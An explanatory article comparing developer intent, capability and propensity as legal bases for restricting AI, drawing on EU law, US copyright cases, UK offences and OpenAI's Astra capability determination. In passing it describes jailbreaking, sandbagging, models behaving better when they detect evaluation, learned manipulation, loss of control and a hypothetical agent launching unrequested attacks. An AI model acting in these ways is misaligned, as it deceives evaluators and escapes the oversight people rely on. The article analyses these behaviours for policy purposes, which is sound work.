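# Design intent, capability and propensity as bases for restricting AI systems

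## What does it mean to restrict AI by intent, capability or propensity?

A legislature can ban a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system or require its developer to test it before sale. An export authority can require a licence, and a company can withhold a model until it has built better protections. Whoever writes such a restriction has to choose which fact about the system or its developer it will depend on. That fact is the *basis* of the restriction.

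Debates over AI rules repeatedly raise three bases for restricting a system. *Design intent* is the purpose for which a developer builds, trains or markets the system. *Capability* is what the system can do when it, or someone using it, tries. *Propensity* is how often the system behaves in a given way when it has the chance. Calling a system "dangerous" can mean that its makers wanted harm, that it is able to do harm, or that it tends to. A rule based on one of these can restrict a system that a rule based on another would allow, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

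### Purpose, ability and tendency

Design intent is the purpose that developers have in mind for a system. It exists before the system does, and it stays the same even if the finished software does something nobody planned. It differs from the user's intent. For example, a fraudster who drafts scam emails with an ordinary chatbot has a purpose that the chatbot's developer does not share. Design intent also does not always match the use a seller declares. A firm could build a tool for breaking into networks and advertise it as a way to check network defences.

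European law relies on the declared use. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An authority can therefore rely on these documents instead of having to work out what the provider was thinking. But the provider writes them and could misstate the purpose. Even an honest declaration doesn't establish how the system will behave, and according to a recital of the Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

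General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because their developers have no single use in mind. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes the resulting dispute. Providers can argue that a possible use is not an intended one, so most duties should fall on the organisation that deploys the model. Regulators can reply that a provider who mentions a high-risk use in its acceptable-use policy has acknowledged it as an intended use.

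A system's capability is what it can do, which depends on the conditions assumed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with ample resources and the best available *elicitation*, meaning testers' efforts to draw out the most a system can do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier Apollo publication by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, separates three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any tools and access. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the tools and access it has, which the framework calls its *affordances*. Reachable capabilities include what it could do after obtaining further affordances for itself. For example, a chatbot in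 cold storage has the absolute capability to converse but no contextual capabilities. If a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, addition is a reachable capability because the model can find an online calculator.

Whether a law limits absolute or contextual capability affects when the limit applies. A limit on absolute capability would apply even to a model that no one could access, while a limit on contextual capability would stop applying if the developer disconnected the model from the internet and apply again if someone reconnected it.

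Propensity is how a system tends to behave, given what it is able to do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually declined politely when users asked for harmful content. Some users still obtained the content by "jailbreaking" the model, which means finding inputs that got round its refusals. The model had been able to produce the content all along but tended not to. Stix and colleagues add that propensity concerns what a system tends to do in real deployment, with ordinary prompts and its safety mechanisms in place. A capability test is meant to measure a system's best performance, and a propensity test its usual behaviour.

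More capability makes success on a task more likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of risk aversion, where reckless systems and overly cautious ones both choose badly. Its mathematical model gives each task an "ideal band" of propensity. A limit on capability is therefore naturally a maximum, while a limit on propensity may need a minimum as well. For example, a rule about refusals might have to stop a model from refusing so rarely that it helps criminals, and also from refusing so often that it won't answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

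The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, already lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include power-seeking and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and the affordances include access to tools.

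### How each basis relates to harm

A restriction aims to prevent harm, so it helps to see where each basis stands on the way to it. A simple decomposition, meant as an illustration and not as a method of forecasting, is:

*chance of harm = chance of an opportunity × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × chance that safeguards fail*

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. "Succeeds" means the attempt would do harm if nothing stopped it. In *misuse*, a person makes the attempt, using the system to hurt others. In *loss of control*, people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system, and the system itself makes the attempt.

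| Factor | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Someone with harmful aims has access to the system | The system has tools and permissions that could do damage |
| Attempt | That person seeks the system's help: user's intent | The system starts a harmful action: propensity |
| Success | The system complies (propensity) and has the skill (capability) | The system has the skill: capability |
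| Safeguards fail | Monitoring and the victim's defences miss the attack | Monitoring, access limits and shutdown do not stop the system |

Capability matters in both misuse and loss of control, because neither a criminal nor a wayward system can do much harm without the necessary skill. Propensity largely determines whether a system attempts harm at all in loss of control, whereas in misuse it matters mainly as the system's willingness to comply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that judging how likely capabilities are to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use them.

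Design intent is not in the table because it acts earlier, through the training data a developer chooses, the behaviour it rewards and the customers it seeks. A developer with bad intentions will usually produce a system with worse values in several rows. But once the system exists, the developer's intent affects the chance of harm only through those rows. This is the main theoretical weakness of intent as a basis for preventing harm, though it may still matter for blame and punishment.

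Because the factors are multiplied, the product is near zero if any one of them is. A rule based on capability alone treats the other factors as if they were high. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) criticise company policies for this, because the companies seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less often how likely that harm was. The resulting thresholds can be too strict, since malicious actors may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

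However, a propensity that looks negligible in a test of a few hundred tasks can matter a great deal in a product with millions of users. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm in each task, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such event over a million tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

The formula has two further limits. It leaves out severity, which most definitions of risk combine with likelihood and which tends to grow with capability. Its factors also influence one another. A very capable system may obtain new opportunities for itself or defeat the safeguards around it, so a rise in capability can raise three of the four factors together.

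Stix and colleagues propose limiting where people deploy a system, what tools it has and what it has permission to do. They call a framework based on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal" but think it is unworkable for loss of control at present, because researchers disagree about which capabilities loss of control would require, what those capabilities consist of and the level at which each becomes critical. Under their approach, a system that transcribes old documents for an army would face lighter limits than one that helps to select targets, however similar the underlying models are. They concede that such limits make systems less useful, and that more advanced systems might persuade people to lift them. The approach also needs someone to control the deployment, and a developer gives up that control by releasing *open weights*, meaning model parameters that anyone can download,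 run and modify.

### The jobs of a basis, and proxies

A rule can use intent, capability or propensity to decide who is covered, to trigger a duty, or to exempt a system from one. The same basis may suit one of these uses and not another. For example, a rough test is tolerable for deciding coverage if being covered only means filing a report, but much less tolerable for triggering a ban.

Koessler and colleagues would use the amount of computation that went into training as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance, as the main trigger for stricter safety measures. They think a direct estimate of risk would be the ideal trigger, but such estimates are still too unreliable to base the decision on.

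Although high capability usually brings duties, the European Commission chapter also exempts developers from one duty partly because a model lacks additional capability. A developer may skip independent outside evaluation of a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed assessment or was on the market before the chapter appeared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or protections that would materially increase the risk.

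Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the best-known *proxy* in AI regulation, meaning an easily measured quantity that stands in for what regulators care about. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute serves as a proxy for risk because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Neither relationship is exact, so Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Its practical advantage is that a developer can predict it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

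Fixed proxies also become outdated as technology advances. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. When it was published in 2025, they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

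In practice, regulators assess intent, capability and propensity through proxies. Compute is the most visible one, but others include a brochure for the developer's purpose, a benchmark score for capability, and a refusal rate for propensity.

### Criteria for comparing the bases

*Measurability* is how reliably someone other than the developer can establish the fact, and with what margin of error. Evidence of capability and propensity comes almost entirely from observing what systems do because, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains, researchers do not yet understand the internal workings of models well enough to judge their safety that way. One working cyberattack proves that a system can produce it, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly. For this reason, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global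 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

Finding little evidence that an AI system is dangerous therefore does little to show that it is safe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the existing tests and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios. It attributed this to the immaturity of the tests and did not conclude that the risk is low.

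*Manipulability* is how easily a developer, or the system itself, can change the finding without changing the danger. A company can quickly reword its sales materials. A developer or a model can lower a capability score by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately scoring below the model's real ability. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A legal threshold gives people a strong reason to aim for a particular result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, cite the general form of this problem, Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

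The last criterion is the rate of *false positives*, which are systems that a rule restricts although they would not have caused the harm it is meant to prevent. *False negatives* are systems that the rule leaves unrestricted and that do cause that harm. Lowering the threshold for restriction generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. False positives are harder to count, because no one can observe whether a system kept off the market would have caused harm.

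### A software-repair agent under each basis

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company builds an AI agent to repair software. The agent reads a fault report, finds the faulty code, writes a correction and tests it. With good elicitation, it can write a working *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, for 60 out of 100 known flaws. In ordinary repair work, it attempts an attack that nobody asked for in 2 of every 10,000 jobs where it could reach a live system. It complies with one in ten open requests for an attack, but with nine in ten requests to "reproduce this fault".

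A rule against systems designed for attack would not cover the agent, because its purpose is to repair flaws. But if the company deliberately taught the agent to write exploits so that it could confirm that a flaw was real, an investigator would have to decide whether writing exploits counts as part of that purpose.

A capability rule with its threshold at half of the known flaws would restrict the agent even if every customer were honest. The same skill makes the agent dangerous and good at its job, so the company could not easily make it safer without making it less useful.

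Under a propensity rule, the result depends on which behaviour the rule names. The agent would probably pass a rule about unprompted attacks. If one job in ten gives it access to a live system and safeguards miss one attack in twenty, the chance of harm per job is 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.6 × 0.05, or six in ten million. It would do worse under a rule about compliance. If an attacker already has an account and asks openly, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.3 per cent. With the more innocent wording, it rises to 2.7 per cent.

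Now suppose the company publishes the agent's weights. Attackers can train away the refusals, so the agent always complies. The company can no longer monitor anyone, so perhaps half of all attacks get through. Each attacker's chance of success becomes 1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, a hundred times the figure for the attacker who asked openly. The company's purpose and the agent's skill have not changed, and a propensity test of the released version would give the same result as before.

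## How is a developer's intent proved, and what does an intent test miss?

Criminal law usually punishes people who mean to cause harm more severely than people who cause the same harm by accident. Restricting AI systems by design intent follows the same principle. A company that builds a tool for fraud seems to deserve a penalty even if the police find the tool before anyone loses money. An intent rule also spares *dual-use* tools, which have both harmful and harmless uses, such as the software-repair agent described earlier.

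An intent rule can also apply before a system exists. A business plan or an internal email can reveal a developer's purpose months before training begins, whereas capability and propensity tests require a system to test. A compute threshold can apply just as early, but it treats all projects of the same size alike.

Intent may help to predict harm even when tests of two systems' current versions show no difference between them. A developer who wants a system to do harm will fix whatever stops it from doing harm and has no reason to add safeguards, while one who wants it to be harmless will usually fix a dangerous fault after learning about it.

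### What counts as proof

Courts and regulators cannot observe a developer's purpose directly, so they infer it. They can look at the developer's stated purpose, advertising, design documents, training data and training objectives, and at what it knows about how customers actually use the product.

US medical device law has long inferred intent in this way. A product's "intended use" helps determine whether it is a medical device. Section 801.4 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*) defines this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Officials therefore do not need to know what anyone privately thought. They can rely on outward evidence such as the firm's statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it.

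The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added the words about design and composition in 2021. According to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), the FDA presented them as a statement of its existing policy. Under the regulation, a firm's knowledge that doctors prescribe its approved device for another condition does not by itself show that the firm intends that use.

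The evidence available to prove intent changes over a product's life. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that, before a device goes on sale, the FDA typically relies on the company's application, especially the draft label. Afterwards it can use a much wider range of evidence. This weakens the argument that intent rules can apply early, because the earlier an authority acts, the more it depends on documents the developer wrote.

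For an AI system, the closest equivalent of "design or composition" is how the developer trained it. If a company sells a "wellness companion" but trained it on psychiatric case notes and rewarded it for correct diagnoses, the company would struggle to deny a medical purpose. Changing the training would also change the system itself, whereas rewording a brochure would not.

Training objectives can be especially revealing of a developer's intent. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a small company whose model proposed new drug molecules, using a score that penalised predicted toxicity. As an exercise for a security conference, the company's researchers changed the score to reward toxicity, and in under six hours the model generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector who read the altered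 scoring function would have had good evidence of the run's purpose. But the harmful version differed very little from the drug-discovery version, so an inspector who looked only at the underlying model could easily have missed the change.

Training data is often ambiguous evidence of intent, because a collection of working exploits can teach a model to attack networks or to recognise attacks on them. A developer's knowledge of actual use depends on how it releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, but one that releases open weights may never learn what people do with them.

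### Declared purpose in European law

The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own documents. The concept comes from product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters points out. It works well for products with an obvious use, such as a lift or a toaster.

The law firm White & Case complains in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the Act's rules on "reasonably foreseeable misuse" do not explain whose intention counts, but the definition of intended purpose answers this by naming the provider. The firm also raises a harder question, whether an authority may infer *oblique intent*, where someone foresees a result as practically certain without wanting it.

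For general-purpose systems, even whether the provider's intent is the one that counts is open to dispute. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, argues that the user sets the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT, because the user decides what to do with it. The Act imposes strict duties on sensitive applications, which it calls "high-risk", and a user who chose such a use might then take on the provider's obligations.

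The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

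Under the draft, silence therefore counts as evidence of intent, and capability determines what the silence covers. The draft's practical effect is still uncertain because the guidelines do not bind courts and the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

### Bans on an objective or an effect

Some of the Act's bans do not require intent. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) concludes that a distorting effect is enough, even if nobody intended it.

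According to the Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulation from training data that contains many examples of it, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns better ratings. It may also learn to deceive because doing so improves its performance on a task. One example in the guidelines is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, stops its undesirable behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

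A ban on effects is close to a propensity rule, since it depends on what the system does in use. But the authority must prove more than a tendency: the technique, an appreciable loss of people's ability to make informed decisions, actual or likely significant harm, and a plausible causal link between them. If the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions, the Commission would not apply the ban.

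Other bans in Article 5 still depend on purpose. A provider may not market a system for the specific purpose of inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a general-purpose system can infer emotions, the guidelines apply the ban mainly to the employer that uses it this way. The provider might not know where customers use the feature, so the Commission mainly expects the provider to exclude this use in its terms and to act if it learns of a breach.

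### Checking purpose against quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offers a way to test a declared purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Their "types and quantities" must also be consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

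It is legal to use chlorine to treat water but not to fill a bomb. The criterion also covers chemicals invented after 1993, which a fixed list could not. The requirement on quantities makes false declarations harder, because a laboratory can plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent to test its detectors, but not several tonnes. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, the treaty also limits each country to one tonne in total.

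Quantity is much weaker evidence of intent for software, because anyone with one copy of a model can make thousands. A closer equivalent would compare a system's abilities with what its declared purpose requires. If a company says it built a customer-service bot and the bot can design pathogens, the mismatch needs explaining. But this comparison requires measuring capability, and it fails for a model sold as able to do almost anything, because almost any ability is consistent with that purpose.

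### Three attempts in copyright law

American copyright law used several of these tests within about twenty years, as copying technology improved. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable for its customers' infringement, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

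The Sony test protects a product based on its lawful capabilities, so a seller needs no evidence about its designers' motives. But a product can pass even if most people use it unlawfully.

Congress chose a different approach for tools that get round digital locks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans trafficking in a tool if any one of three conditions holds:

- its maker primarily designed or produced it to get round a lock;
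- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from getting round a lock;
- the seller markets it for getting round a lock.

A tool with many lawful uses can still be illegal because of its design or marketing. US export law has a similar-sounding phrase, "specially designed", which raises its own problems of interpretation.

*Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000) concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. The defendants argued that its programmers had wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux. The federal judge held that this motive did not matter, because the program's immediate purpose was to defeat the encryption. When a law describes the forbidden purpose as a technical function, proof that someone deliberately built the function is nearly proof of intent. A law against AI systems "designed to write exploits" would therefore probably cover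 the software-repair agent if its developer had taught it that skill, while a law against systems "designed to attack" would not.

The Supreme Court returned to the developer's aims in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. The copyright owners' statistician estimated that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The lower courts had nevertheless ruled for the software companies, relying on *Sony*, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Under its rule, known as *inducement*, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if its statements or other active steps show that object.

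The Court found evidence of intent in three facts: the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for piracy; they had not tried to develop filters; and their advertising income rose with heavy use. But the Court said that if a product had substantial lawful uses, a lack of filters would not be enough without other evidence of intent. A more discreet company distributing the same software might have escaped liability. The justices did not settle whether *Sony* would have protected it, and two groups of three disagreed about this in separate opinions.

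The sequence is only a rough natural experiment, because the technology changed between the cases and section 1201 regulates a different act from the one in *Sony* and *Grokster*. But it does show that courts could use inducement to hold liable companies that a test of lawful capability had protected, based on evidence of what those companies had said and done. Inducement was little help against an equally harmful product whose maker had left no such evidence.

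### Tools for making sexual images

Current laws on AI image generators combine purpose with other facts. Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply a generator of "purported intimate images", often called a nudification tool. The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Prosecutors need only show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the maker built or supplied the tool for this use. They do not have to prove what the maker privately wanted. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent.

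Section 72 of the same Act makes it an offence, carrying up to five years in prison, to possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. It applies to anything "made or adapted for use" in creating the images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that one target is AI models optimised for this. A person who possesses or supplies such a tool has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The offence was not yet in force in late July 2026.

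Britain has also recognised that punishing bad intent will not make ordinary models safe. The government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a measure to help companies check that their safeguards work. Testers need legal protection because a test that gets past the safeguards could produce an illegal image.

The EU's ban goes further towards regulating systems that nobody designed for abuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit providers from marketing systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a system if making such material is its intended purpose. It also covers a system that lacks adequate safeguards if its design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant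 technical modification.

An explanatory recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. The safeguards must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. The rule for users is narrower and depends on their purpose, so it does not cover accidental generation.

Four hypothetical systems illustrate how these rules would probably apply:

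| System | UK offence on intimate-image tools | EU ban on providers |
|---|---|---|
| A website that offers to undress photographs of strangers | Applies, because the offer reveals the purpose | Applies, because of intended purpose |
| A general image service with no working filters | Depends on what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances | Applies if users can reliably obtain the images |
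| A general image service with strong filters that a few users defeat | Unlikely to apply, given the provider's precautions | Unlikely to apply if the safeguards are adequate and the provider responds to misuse |
| An open-weights model that a stranger retrains to make nudes | Applies to the stranger, who adapted it for that use | Applies to the stranger if they market it, and to the original provider only if the change was minor and safeguards were inadequate |

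The EU ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The same day, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, NewsIreland.EU reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but sites like these tend to advertise what they do, so proving their purpose is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding the operators and making them comply may be harder.

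### Models without a single purpose

The main objection to an intent test is that it misses dangers nobody planned, because developers of general-purpose models do not choose each ability separately. In an early example, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reported that GPT-3 could write simple programs although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to.

The EU AI Act itself largely abandons purpose as a criterion for these models. It defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither definition refers to the provider's intended use.

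Loss of control is an even harder case for an intent rule. Few developers would set out to build a system that escapes their control, so a rule that applied only to developers with this aim would restrict almost no one. A rule could instead forbid aiming to build a system with very advanced capabilities, but then intent would matter only because of the capabilities intended.

However, developers can foresee capabilities they didn't design. If each larger model has been better at finding security flaws than the one before, the developer can expect the next one to improve as well. Defenders of fault-based rules can therefore reply that, even without a harmful purpose, the law can punish people who knowingly take unjustified risks or fail to notice risks that a careful person would have noticed.

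Lawyers commonly arrange these forms of fault on a scale. Applied to AI developers, the scale looks roughly like this:

| Standard | What an authority must prove about the developer | What it must prove about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer wanted the harmful result | Little, if planning or attempting it is already an offence |
| Knowledge | The developer was practically certain of the result | The system produces that result |
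| Recklessness | The developer knew of a substantial, unjustified risk and went ahead | The risk was substantial |
| Negligence | The developer should have known of the risk | A careful developer would have found the risk |

Standards lower than intent cover more of the unplanned dangers, but they depend more on evidence about the system. To prove recklessness, which also appears as a standard in the 2026 US bill to ban superintelligent AI, an authority must show that the risk was real and substantial. For an AI model, the evidence for this is usually test results or incidents, and design documents alone would rarely be enough.

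Recklessness also requires awareness, which may discourage testing. A developer that never measures its model's hacking skill can more easily claim that it did not know of the danger. A negligence standard reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because failing to test can itself be negligent. The UK's "cause to suspect" wording and the EU's "reasonably foreseeable" wording have a similar effect.

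At this point an intent rule has partly become a capability rule. To show that prohibited images are a "reproducible outcome", an EU authority would have to prompt the system and record what it produces. The provider's good intentions would not be a defence. Unlike under a pure capability rule, the provider could still avoid the ban by adding adequate safeguards, but that difference matters only if safeguards work. If users can remove every safeguard from an open-weights model, and the law counts their removal as foreseeable, then whether the ban applies depends on what the model can do.

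A foreseeability standard also misses some dangerous models. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A month later, users discover a new way of prompting it that reveals a dangerous ability. The developer did not want or know about the ability and could not reasonably have predicted it, so none of the four standards would justify a penalty for the release. An authority would need a rule based on the ability itself to restrict the model.

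## How is capability measured, and how certain are the results?

Testers can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to cause harm, and they don't need a theory of the model's or its developer's motives to do so. If a model can write exploits for the software that runs a power grid, testers can discover this in a closed laboratory, using copies of the software. The developer or an authority can then act before release.

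A capability rule also covers misuse and theft. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, whatever safeguards the developer had in place. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument covering both ordinary use of the product and theft of the weights.

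All of this depends on measuring capability accurately, which companies try to do in several steps.

### From threat model to decision

A company usually starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause a particular harm and what currently stops them. For example, most people lack the expertise to make biological weapons, so the company asks whether its model could provide it.

Next, the company sets a capability threshold for that threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for cyberattacks. At Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack. At Tier 2, it removes a bottleneck for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At Tier 3, it can break into many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plan and carry out new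 kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

Some thresholds also need a baseline. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the threshold would move as ordinary tools improved, and each new model might look like only a small step beyond the last.

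Testers use proxy tests, such as having the model find flaws in copies of real software, to judge whether it has reached Tier 3, because they cannot let it attack a real power grid. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The testers then try to get the model's best performance. They can improve the prompts, add tools, allow more time and attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks.

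Experts then interpret the results. OpenAI may ask specialists to attack the system or commission outside evaluations, and it reaches a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its Tier 3 definition uses words such as "many" and "hardened", so careful people could disagree about what the same scores show. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

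Outside reviewers may also reject the company's conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR had access to some non-public material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In the final step, OpenAI considers how likely and how large the remaining harm would be with its safeguards in place. If the risk is still too high, it does not deploy the model without further protections.

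### Why a failed test proves little

A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, the wrong tools, too little time or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of independent attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures (0.98^10), while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. One success is enough for many cyberattacks, because the attacker can check automatically whether each attempt worked.

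Measured capability depends heavily on how success is defined. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 difficult software tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably. Testers estimated that each task would take a person more than eight hours. A regulator worried about a determined attacker should care about the 14, though a business that needs dependable work might care about the four. Because so few hard tasks are left, the set is also a poor measure of how much further the model's ability extends.

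Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of better elicitation in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They assumed an attacker with a model and a small, fixed budget of computing power, who could let the model try repeatedly, give it more steps per task, refine its prompts or workflow, or train it on its own successful solutions. They tested these methods on InterCode CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. With eight hours on one high-end Nvidia H100 chip and no outside help, the methods raised performance by more than 40 per cent. For example, a model that first solved 50 of 100 puzzles would then solve more than 70.

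The puzzles are much easier than attacks on well-defended systems, so the same percentage may not apply to the most advanced models. But the budget was tiny compared with what a criminal group or government could spend, and the attacker did not need to start with a better model.

For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. A regulator who wants to know that a model is safe needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

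Easy proxy tests can help set an upper bound on a model's capability. If a model repeatedly fails to exploit simple flaws despite serious elicitation, it probably cannot break into a well-defended bank. But OpenAI warns that a model that passes such tests has not necessarily reached the capability threshold, because a real attack involves difficulties that the tests leave out. As models improve and begin to pass the easy tests, developers lose their best evidence that a model is below the threshold but still lack proof that it has reached it.

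A finding can also become outdated. Someone may invent a better tool or prompting method months after the test and raise an unchanged model's capability above a threshold. If the developer has openly released the model's weights, it cannot recall them.

### The Astra determination

OpenAI had to make a decision under this kind of uncertainty in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. Internal tests over a few days had shown significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on these results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

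A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help by finding and developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A *zero-day* exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out entire cyberattacks of a new kind against well-defended targets, given only the general goal. Tier 3 in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded almost identically. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, one level lower, at "High".

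OpenAI did not announce that Astra had done any of these things, and it said the model had played no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It still tested its safeguards more and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began using automated monitors to check every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors processed the model's written reasoning and could alert security staff, who would interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

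The case supports the claim that a capability rule can work early, since the restrictions began before release, when Astra had caused no known harm. It also shows how a developer can act on an uncertain result by requiring proof that the model is safe. The consequences of a mistake were moderate because the company paused some activities and did not abandon the model. A version called GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by November 2026.

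A legal ban with the same burden of proof would do much more harm. It could cover any model good enough to pass the available tests, even one without the dangerous ability. The announcement included no test scores, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to the threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

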